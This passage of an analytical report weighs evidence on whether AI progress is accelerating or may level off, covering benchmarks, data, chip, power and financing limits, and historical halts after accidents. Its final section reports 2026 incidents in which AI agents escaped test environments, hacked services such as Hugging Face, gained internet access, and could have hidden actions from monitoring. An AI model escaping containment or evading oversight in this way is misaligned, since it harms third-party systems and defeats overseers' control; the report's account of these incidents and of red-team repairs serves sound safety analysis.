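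METR partly agrees. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. This is hard to reconcile with a fit that has only two slopes. If AI's contribution kept growing while the other causes stayed as strong, the line should have kept getting steeper. For the new slope to hold steady, the other causes would have had to weaken as AI's contribution grew. The data are too sparse to show which happened, although METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

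Late adoption of reinforcement learning therefore explains the start of the break at least as well as AI assistance does. The case that AI assistance explains the pace in October 2026 is stronger, because METR had seen internal data on algorithms, staffing and compute, though outsiders still have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

### Tests and real work

Even a well-measured change in AECI reflects only tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's November analysis, argues that this requirement biases benchmarks in general, because they include only tasks that a computer can mark as a success or failure and so leave out much of the confusion of real work. He finds a gap between benchmark-based projections and internal data from OpenAI and Google, which grew during 2026.

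His data are better evidence of how capable AI is than of whether Anthropic sped up, because a short horizon on real work could still be growing twice as fast as before. The slow growth he finds in OpenAI's horizon between June and October is more relevant, but OpenAI's own break came in 2024, and Anthropic could have progressed quickly during the same months.

METR warns in its summary that AECI's focus on checkable tasks may exaggerate the acceleration. But it also cites evidence that AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. The summary is available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

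Time horizons can't settle whether AI progress has sped up either, because multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a constant rate would appear to speed up as their time horizons crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, and then to slow down.

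In METR's newer work on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Will the faster pace last?

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so other researchers can't check whether METR overlooked something.

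Without a bottleneck, the faster pace could continue, but whether it does also depends on the cause. If most of the gain comes from AI assistance, better models should sustain it and might increase it. METR found that AI still mainly assisted people and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, although staff described early signs of more independent work. If most of the gain comes from a late expansion of reinforcement learning, it could fade once that training takes up a large share of Anthropic's compute.

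Anthropic's next models should help to decide between these possibilities. After six months, a company that kept gaining 29 points a year would be 7 points ahead of one that fell back to 15, and after a year it would be 14 points ahead. Even the 7-point gap is larger than the usual error in a single score, so outsiders could see it by the middle of 2027 if Anthropic keeps releasing its best models soon after it trains them.

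## What could make progress level off?

METR found no bottleneck likely to stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. Over a longer period, companies could run short of text, chips, electricity or money, or their training methods could stop producing gains. Most of these limits would slow progress rather than end it. A fall from 14 ECI points a year to 7 would make many forecasts wrong even though the index would still be rising.

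A flat test score is even weaker evidence of a plateau. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a benchmark with the slope of the original ARC-AGI, and the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year. By Epoch's formula, the score reaches 99.4% after one year and 99.97% after two. The second year brings as much progress as the first but raises the score by less than one percentage point. Evidence of a plateau has to come from tests that the best models still often fail, and it has to cover a period much longer than the usual gap between releases.

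### Training data

Language models learn mainly from text written by people, and the supply is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. They expected developers to be using all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

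*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by only 3% a year, while the compute for pretraining, the initial training on text, grows fourfold. Under the standard recipe, model size and data grow in equal proportion, so four times the compute requires twice as much text.

Developers could keep making progress after the training text ran out by enlarging their models without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues think this could be equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a little over three years of growth.

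Developers can also train on the same text repeatedly, but a model trained on it too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising large weights (the numbers a model learns) much more strongly and by averaging the predictions of several models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best one. If demand for text doubles every year, that would delay a shortage by about 2.4 years.

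*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a second technique, which hides random words during training, and found it was worth about 1.3 times more data, or less than five months. The study also found that scarce data hurts large models more than small ones, so making models larger may compensate for a data shortage less than the older estimates suggest. Both teams ran their main experiments on a few hundred million tokens, about a millionth of the public stock, so their savings may not carry over to frontier models.

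Estimates of such limits can change. In an earlier version of the data forecast, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages worked as well as books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Researchers also found that models could be trained on the same text several times, which increased the estimate by another factor of two to five. Data shortages probably slow pretraining, but they are a poor reason to expect a plateau by 2028.

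### Chips, memory and power

Memory is the scarcest part of the hardware supply. Buyers get only about half of what they ask for in DRAM (the standard working memory of computers). Micron, a leading manufacturer, expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and 2028 and has already sold 75% of its planned 2027 output, according to TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026). The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*.

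New factories take years to build. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, when one of its new plants, a $13 billion project, should open, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. But manufacturers benefit when customers fear a shortage. The head of the computer maker Acer accuses them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins and expects prices of ordinary parts to fall in the second half of 2027. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also points to a risk of overcapacity later.

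AI companies are also better placed than most buyers to withstand the shortage. Manufacturers have good reason to serve large data-centre customers first, so the shortage affects makers of phones and home computers sooner. For AI companies, it mainly raises the price of compute and prevents them from expanding suddenly.

Electricity is a harder limit to get round. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* summarises figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is tracking 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts (GW) to 17 GW in two years, almost threefold a year, and should reach 50 GW when construction is complete. At the recent pace, they would reach 50 GW in one year and about 1,200 GW in four, ten times the current capacity of all the world's data centres. The IEA expects the world total to double by 2030, from 120 GW to 240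 GW.

More efficient chips can make up part of the difference, but AI's power use seems unlikely to keep tripling. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports the insurance broker Howden's estimate that US data-centre power demand grows 19% a year and the grid only 2%. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* wrongly treats this ratio of growth rates as demand ten times larger than supply. Data centres' share of the US grid was 5% in 2025. At Howden's rates it would be about 11% in 2030, which would seriously strain the grid but come nowhere near exhausting it.

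Companies are trying to bypass the grid with their own power plants. The US waiting list for new large gas turbines is roughly six years, according to Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026). Anthropic therefore took over another company's order for smaller gas-fired generators, in a $3.4 billion deal for up to 1.7 GW, with delivery expected within two years. Such deals get individual companies past the queue, but they can't multiply the supply of electricity every year.

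### Money

On 5 November 2026, two days after US voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections, the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq index entered a correction, meaning it was at least 10% below its peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By about two weeks later, the seven largest US technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in market value over six weeks (The Standard, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*).

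Borrowing costs affect construction more directly than share prices do. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, has bonds due in 2031 that yielded almost 18% by 25 November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A company that borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it evenly over five years would pay about $2.4 billion a year at 6% interest and $3.2 billion at 18%. At the higher rate, its customers would have to pay about a third more for the same compute just to cover the loan.

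The largest companies depend less on such loans. On 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off, Anthropic raised $91 billion by selling shares to the public for the first time, although within days the shares were trading well below their offering price. Investors were also reacting partly to politics, not only to doubts about AI. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

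Over several years, revenue matters more than the stock market. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both tripled every year, and it presents compute as the cause. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online debate, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the reverse, that growing revenue lets OpenAI buy more compute. If he is right, a slowdown in sales would also slow the growth of compute, but only after companies had finished the data centres they had already financed.

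### From slower compute to slower progress

Power and money both point to slower growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has three main assumptions:

- The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
- Algorithms improve according to the same growth equation that economists use for a takeoff, but compute for experiments is the only research input. More researchers, human or AI, make no difference, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.
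- Companies split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions.

Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Together with the assumptions, this implies

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. Slower compute growth therefore does damage twice, by shrinking training runs and by slowing the search for better algorithms. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and so does the horizon's. When Whitfill and colleagues let the number of human researchers keep growing as before, the horizon's growth rate still falls by about 45%.

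They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one working month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than it otherwise would. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later either way, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slowdown.

The table applies the rule to today's trends, assuming that fourfold growth in compute produced the recent pace and that the ECI slows in the same proportion.

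| Growth in compute | Horizon doubles every | ECI points a year | ECI in November 2028, from 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 131 days | 14 | 202 |
| 2-fold a year | 262 days | 7 | 188 |
| 1.4-fold a year | 524 days | 3.5 | 181 |

Progress continues even in the last row. In this model, it levels off only if compute stops growing, and then gradually, because the existing chips can still run new experiments.

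The evidence for the rule is mixed. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of open models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes. They found a roughly straight line between the logarithms of compute and horizon, though it flattened slightly at the top. If returns to compute do diminish, the delays become much longer. For example, the delay for a one-week horizon would be seven years instead of two.

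Growth in the AI computing capacity added each quarter fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. Under the model, the ECI should then have grown more slowly, but its growth sped up when reasoning models arrived. This does not refute the model, because the capacity figures cover the whole industry rather than research compute at one company. But it suggests that a new method can outweigh slower compute growth for at least a couple of years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth only "somewhat", because companies would invest more in algorithms.

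The forecast dates are also already too late. The time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would reach one working month by spring 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would therefore mainly delay horizons longer than a month.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reasoning models improved as developers spent more compute on reinforcement learning and users let the finished models think for longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared the two methods using charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. On a school mathematics competition, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times more compute.

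Such poor returns hardly mattered at first, because reinforcement learning was cheap. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total training cost, but once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. In October 2025, Ord thought that leading companies were close to that point and that one more tenfold increase would end the cheap gains. Companies could still improve results by letting models think longer, but they must pay for that every time someone uses the model.

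Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both parts of the argument. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 next year. Ord also estimated his training slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one training method improved more than twice as fast as another with added compute. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's figure of 10,000 to 100.

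The reply's argument about training is stronger than its argument about cost. Falling prices make last year's abilities cheap, but companies still pay full price for each advance in their newest models, and those advances determine whether the ECI keeps rising. Better training methods could keep the advances affordable, but outsiders can't measure the returns because companies keep the necessary data private.

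Ord's forecast is milder than his essay might suggest. In the Tremlett and Ord discussion, he guesses that the boost from adding compute will roughly halve. He expects only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the fast progress of 2026 doesn't contradict him. If the ECI is still gaining 14 points or more a year at the end of 2027, either he was wrong or companies found something new to scale.

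### A limit of the method itself

Some critics think there is a limit to what language models can do, however much compute they get. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly. He has also argued that their mistakes accumulate. If each word had a one in 1,000 chance of making an answer irreversibly wrong, a 1,000-word answer would be right only 37% of the time, and a 5,000-word answer less than 1% of the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training examples and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols.

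The argument about accumulating mistakes has held up poorly. It assumes that models can't notice and correct their errors, but reasoning models often do, and the time horizons METR measures have grown from minutes to many hours. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests them in unfamiliar situations, also rose steeply in 2026.

The criticism is more convincing for work that is hard to grade. Ord points out that reinforcement learning improves only abilities that developers can check and care enough about to train. Progress on mathematics and coding could therefore continue while judgement in management or medicine levelled off, and an index built from gradable tests would not show the plateau.

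### S-curves

An S-curve switches from speeding up to slowing down at its inflection point. The standard form is

h = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

where h is the horizon at time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the inflection date and g is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(−g·t₀)·e^(g·t). Doubling K and moving t₀ back by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged, so early data can't distinguish a low ceiling soon from a high ceiling later.

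An S-curve falls away from an exponential slowly. It is 10% below the exponential when it has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below, or one doubling, at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon covers three and a half doublings, so even that gap could easily be lost in the error of a single measurement.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) showed that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. The paper used the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. A single S-curve put the inflection point at 6 June 2025 and typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

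That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, so the few newest models, with the longest horizons, dominate the result. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight.

Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The base-model curve inflects on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. In this model, reasoning took over just as progress in base models was running out, which made two S-curves look like one exponential. The combined forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

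The single S-curve has clearly failed. Its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. By May 2026, METR was reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours. Changes to METR's tasks in January 2026 may explain some of the difference, but probably no more than a factor of three.

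The two-part model's predictions have also been poor. Until July they matched the seven-month trend, which, extrapolated from GPT-5's horizon, would have reached only about five and a half hours by May. METR can't reliably measure what happened after July, but the ECI record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, twice the gain expected from the trend.

Ge and colleagues could reply that a new breakthrough, such as AI help with research, has started a third S-curve. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any continued growth could count as another curve. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and they are still right to warn that a good fit to past horizons can't show how long the growth will last.

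### Earlier announcements of a wall

Returns to larger pretraining runs had weakened by November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Models without reasoning have since gained only about 6 ECI points a year. Many people in the field concluded that progress had stopped, but they were only partly right. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and by August 2025 the ECI record stood at 150, 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024.

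GPT-5 then set off a second round of such claims. Many users had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Marcus called the model overhyped and underwhelming. Its ECI score was in line with the existing upward trend. Over the next 15 months, the record score rose another 24 points, or about 19 a year.

In both cases, critics compared a new model with its famous predecessor rather than with the trend. When a company releases improvements every few months, one model will rarely be dramatically better than the last, even if progress is fast.

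These failures are a reason to distrust the next announcement, but they are weaker evidence about whether shortages of electricity or memory could slow progress. Companies got around the weakening returns to pretraining with reasoning models because they had plenty of chips to use in a different way. A shortage of power or memory would restrict every method that runs on those chips, including any successor to reinforcement learning.

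## What has halted other technologies after an accident?

Unlike a shortage of electricity or memory, a freeze after an accident applies only to what the people who order it are willing and able to stop. In the best-known cases from other technologies, the halt usually covered one product, one company or one kind of experiment.

| Case | Who stopped what | Dates | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
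| Recombinant DNA (no accident) | Biologists put off some gene-splicing experiments worldwide | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Fast growth under safety rules |
| Three Mile Island | The US regulator stopped licensing new reactors to operate | March 1979 to August 1980 | 17 months | Licensing resumed, but new orders did not |
| Death of Jesse Gelsinger | The US medicines regulator stopped gene therapy trials at one institute | From January 2000 | Permanent there | Trials elsewhere dipped, then grew |
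| Leukaemia in a French gene therapy trial | The same regulator stopped US trials of a similar method | January to April 2003 | 3 months | Trials resumed with safeguards |
| US laboratory accidents of 2014 | The US government paused funding for some virus research | October 2014 to December 2017 | 38 months | Funding resumed, with extra review |
| Uber test car | Uber stopped its road tests, and Arizona barred it | March to December 2018 | 9 months | Uber sold the unit in 2020, while rivals continued |
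| Boeing 737 MAX | Regulators worldwide grounded one type of plane | March 2019 to November 2020 (US) | 20 months | Flights resumed |
| Cruise robotaxi | California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise then stopped nationwide | From October 2023 | Permanent for its robotaxis | The largest rival expanded |

The six temporary halts lasted a median of 13 months. At 14 ECI points a year, a complete stop of that length would put the AI frontier about 15 points below its previous trend. But none of these halts stopped a whole technology everywhere.

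### How far the halts reached

The 737 MAX grounding came closest to a worldwide stop. Faulty sensor readings set off software that pushed the plane's nose down, which contributed to crashes that killed 346 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Regulators didn't ground the plane after the first crash. After the second, China's regulator grounded it within a day, and the American regulator did so two days after that. Airlines flew other planes during the grounding. Boeing was still building fewer 737s in 2025 than before the grounding, but the pandemic and another accident in 2024 had also reduced production.

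A halt at one company may do little to slow a technology, as the history of driverless cars shows. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. That December, Uber's competitor Waymo opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. By then Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

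The same could happen in AI. If the leading company stopped and a rival five ECI points behind kept gaining 14 points a year, the rival would catch up in about four months.

The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research was the longest temporary halt in the table and one of the narrowest. This research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The government paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS after accidents in its own laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. None of those accidents involved the experiments it paused. The pause first stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. It may have lasted so long partly because few people outside the field lost anything by waiting.

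In July 1974, although no accident had occurred, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg called for a worldwide moratorium on recombinant-DNA experiments that might, for example, give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. By 1978, researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

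### What did Three Mile Island stop?

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the problem and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that in August 1980 it granted its first full-power licence since the accident, and that it granted more than 40 others over the next nine years. Most of those reactors had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

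Orders for new US nuclear reactors collapsed years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for ending the growth of US nuclear power. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 42 orders in 1973, four in 1975, two in 1978 and none from 1979 to 2003. Utilities had already deferred 70 reactors by September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

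*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a post by Koomey and Nate Hultman, gives other reasons for the lack of new nuclear orders. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities usually keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which added heavily to the cost of plants that took many years to build. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these and other factors together did more than the accident to prevent new orders.

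They also point out that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. This shows that the industry was already in trouble, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from the accident. By the Energy Information Administration's count, utilities cancelled 46 reactors in the five years before 1979 and 54 in the five years from 1979. Fewer unfinished reactors remained in the second period, so the share of reactors on order that utilities cancelled rose from about 23% to 43%. Very high interest rates probably explain part of that increase, and the accident may explain some of the rest.

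Because of the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also began to require evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of a plant. New York State refused to help plan an evacuation around Shoreham, a reactor on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to operate it.

Comparing countries is another way to separate the accident's effect from that of other conditions at the time. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) studied reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, allowing for each country's energy use and its construction in the previous year. Three Mile Island had no clear effect on construction worldwide but strongly reduced it in the United States. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, reduced construction worldwide. Its effect ended after nine years in China, 13 in India and 19 in South Korea.

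Those durations are less certain than they look. For each country, Csereklyei tried 30,504 combinations of how long the effects of three accidents might have lasted, then kept the one that fitted best. This creates the same problem as choosing the date of a bend in AI progress after looking at the data. In one result, a 1969 accident at a Swiss reactor appears to hold back Chinese construction until 2004, which Csereklyei considers unlikely. The method could also wrongly link Three Mile Island to a US slump that had other causes.

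Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that growth in the number of working reactors fell sharply after Chernobyl. When they controlled for wealth or existing trends, growth fell by at least one reactor a year in the average democracy and by about 0.3 in other countries. But reactors take years to build, so the number that opened in the late 1980s partly reflects decisions made in the 1970s. That is certainly true of the United States, where orders had stopped eight years before Chernobyl.

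Three Mile Island clearly caused the licensing pause and probably helped end some reactor projects already in trouble. But it is much weaker evidence that one accident can end decades of healthy growth.

### Did one death halt gene therapy?

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a genetic liver disease, died in September 1999, four days after researchers gave him a virus carrying a corrected gene. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the trials at the University of Pennsylvania institute that had treated him.

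Two children in the French trial then developed a leukaemia-like illness after a treatment that had worked against their immune disorder. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that the FDA responded in January 2003 by halting all US trials that used the same class of virus in blood stem cells. It eased the ban three months later.

*Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* claims that these cases brought gene therapy development "to a halt" for years. *Gene therapies development* describes temporary drops in the number of trials after reports of harm, then a marked rise between 2012 and 2015, which suggests a milder effect. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, 13 years after Gelsinger's death.

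The accidents can't explain all of that delay, because the treatments had achieved little since the first trials around 1990. Researchers needed safer ways to deliver genes whether or not regulators stopped any trials. Like nuclear power, gene therapy already had serious problems before its accidents.

### Accidents that stopped little

Csereklyei names ten nuclear accidents that were rated at least five on the international seven-point scale, or were serious enough to be. Major national halts or phase-outs followed only three of them (30%): Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Counting only those three would put the rate at 100%, so a list of famous halts can't show how often accidents cause halts.

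The other seven include the 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain and an explosion of radioactive waste at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union the same year. Both countries went on building reactors. Kyshtym was a military site and received very little press coverage. Without Kyshtym and two other Soviet accidents that the authorities concealed, the rate rises to three in seven, or 43%. That figure is still rough, because the list is incomplete and the three halts differed greatly in size.

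Selective memory can distort the rate even more. Suppose ten of 100 serious accidents lead to a long halt. If people remember nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half the accidents they remember will have led to a halt, five times the true rate of 10%.

Near misses are even easier to forget. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the kind of valve that failed there had also failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers at Davis-Besse asked for a warning to be sent to all similar plants, but Csereklyei reports that it got lost in the administrative process. Deaths do not guarantee a halt either. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, but the chemical industry kept growing.

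### What makes a halt wide and lasting?

Regulators can act fastest when they already have the power to stop something. An airliner needs a certificate to carry passengers and a reactor needs a licence to run, so an agency only has to withdraw or withhold permission. The gain-of-function pause worked through government funding, so it could directly stop only work that received it.

Neither method would work well on frontier AI. No US agency licenses the training of frontier models, and companies pay for most of it themselves. EU law lets the European Commission restrict a model's sale in Europe, but that would not stop a company from training it in California. After a disaster, a government might find emergency powers, though using them would probably be slower and easier to challenge in court than suspending a licence. Companies can also pause their own work, as some did in 2026, but that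 doesn't bind their competitors.

A halt is easier to agree on and check when there are few operators, and frontier AI does have few. A handful of companies train the leading models, and they rely on a small number of chip suppliers and on data centres too large to hide easily. The biologists of 1974 had a similar advantage because few laboratories could do the experiments that worried them. However, the driverless-car cases show that even in a small industry, other companies can carry on when one stops.

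Visible victims add to the pressure on governments to halt a technology. Gelsinger was "the first person ever publicly identified" as having died in a gene therapy trial, according to a passage quoted in *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*. But a halt doesn't require deaths. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet the evacuation and days of conflicting official statements frightened the public. An AI system that caused deaths or cut off a city's electricity would put much more pressure on governments than one that broke into a company's computers, because a break-in may produce no such scenes.

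Halts also last longer when people have an alternative. US utilities could burn coal or gas, and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* cites the appeal of gas as a major reason no reactor construction began between 1977 and 2013. Suppliers of the alternative may also campaign for the halt. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, donations from fossil-fuel companies became associated with more anti-nuclear votes in the US Congress, and British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power.

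A freeze on training new AI models might be tolerable for some time, because customers could keep using the existing ones. Withdrawing models that businesses already rely on would cause immediate disruption. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the coal industry, a large competitor that would profit from a long halt and lobby to extend it.

Rivalry between states is the clearest obstacle to a worldwide freeze. Other countries kept building reactors after Three Mile Island, and a US halt on AI would give China a chance to catch up. Rivalry can also spread a halt, as when China grounded Boeing's planes before the United States did, but that did little harm to China's own aircraft industry. China could likewise ban an American AI model with little harm to its own AI industry and continue training its own models.

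An industry's financial health before an accident may matter as much as any of these conditions. Reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, and Cruise was losing billions of dollars before its accident. Boeing, by contrast, had thousands of unfilled orders for the 737 MAX, which gave it strong reasons to get the plane flying again. Frontier AI has rapidly growing revenue, which should shorten a halt, but it also depends on heavy borrowing and investment. A serious accident during a slump like that of November 2026 could therefore do more lasting damage than the same accident during a boom. Forecasters who treat a halt and a shortage of money as unrelated will underestimate the chance of both happening together.

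## Did the AI incidents of 2026 slow development?

After the AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for between 11 days and several weeks. Even the shortest temporary halt in the other industries lasted three months. If the pauses slowed AI progress at all, the loss was too small to see in the ECI.

### The incidents and the pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* reports that hundreds of agents took part. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, an online service for programmers, earlier in the year, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief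 executive, Dario Amodei, noted that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

| Company | What stopped | When | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, according to OpenAI | The same |
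| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks, announced at the end of August | Other training, model releases |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, according to reports on 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
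| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller research projects, model releases |

The Hugging Face attack was one reason for OpenAI's August pause. Another was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI later said that the pause "did not halt all research". It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but in mid-September The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still described that run as reportedly on hold. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise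 tasks) after two incidents of its own, one involving Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed it 11 days later (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access.

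Outsiders have not confirmed that all the repairs worked. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several further weaknesses during an earlier review, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not checked the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

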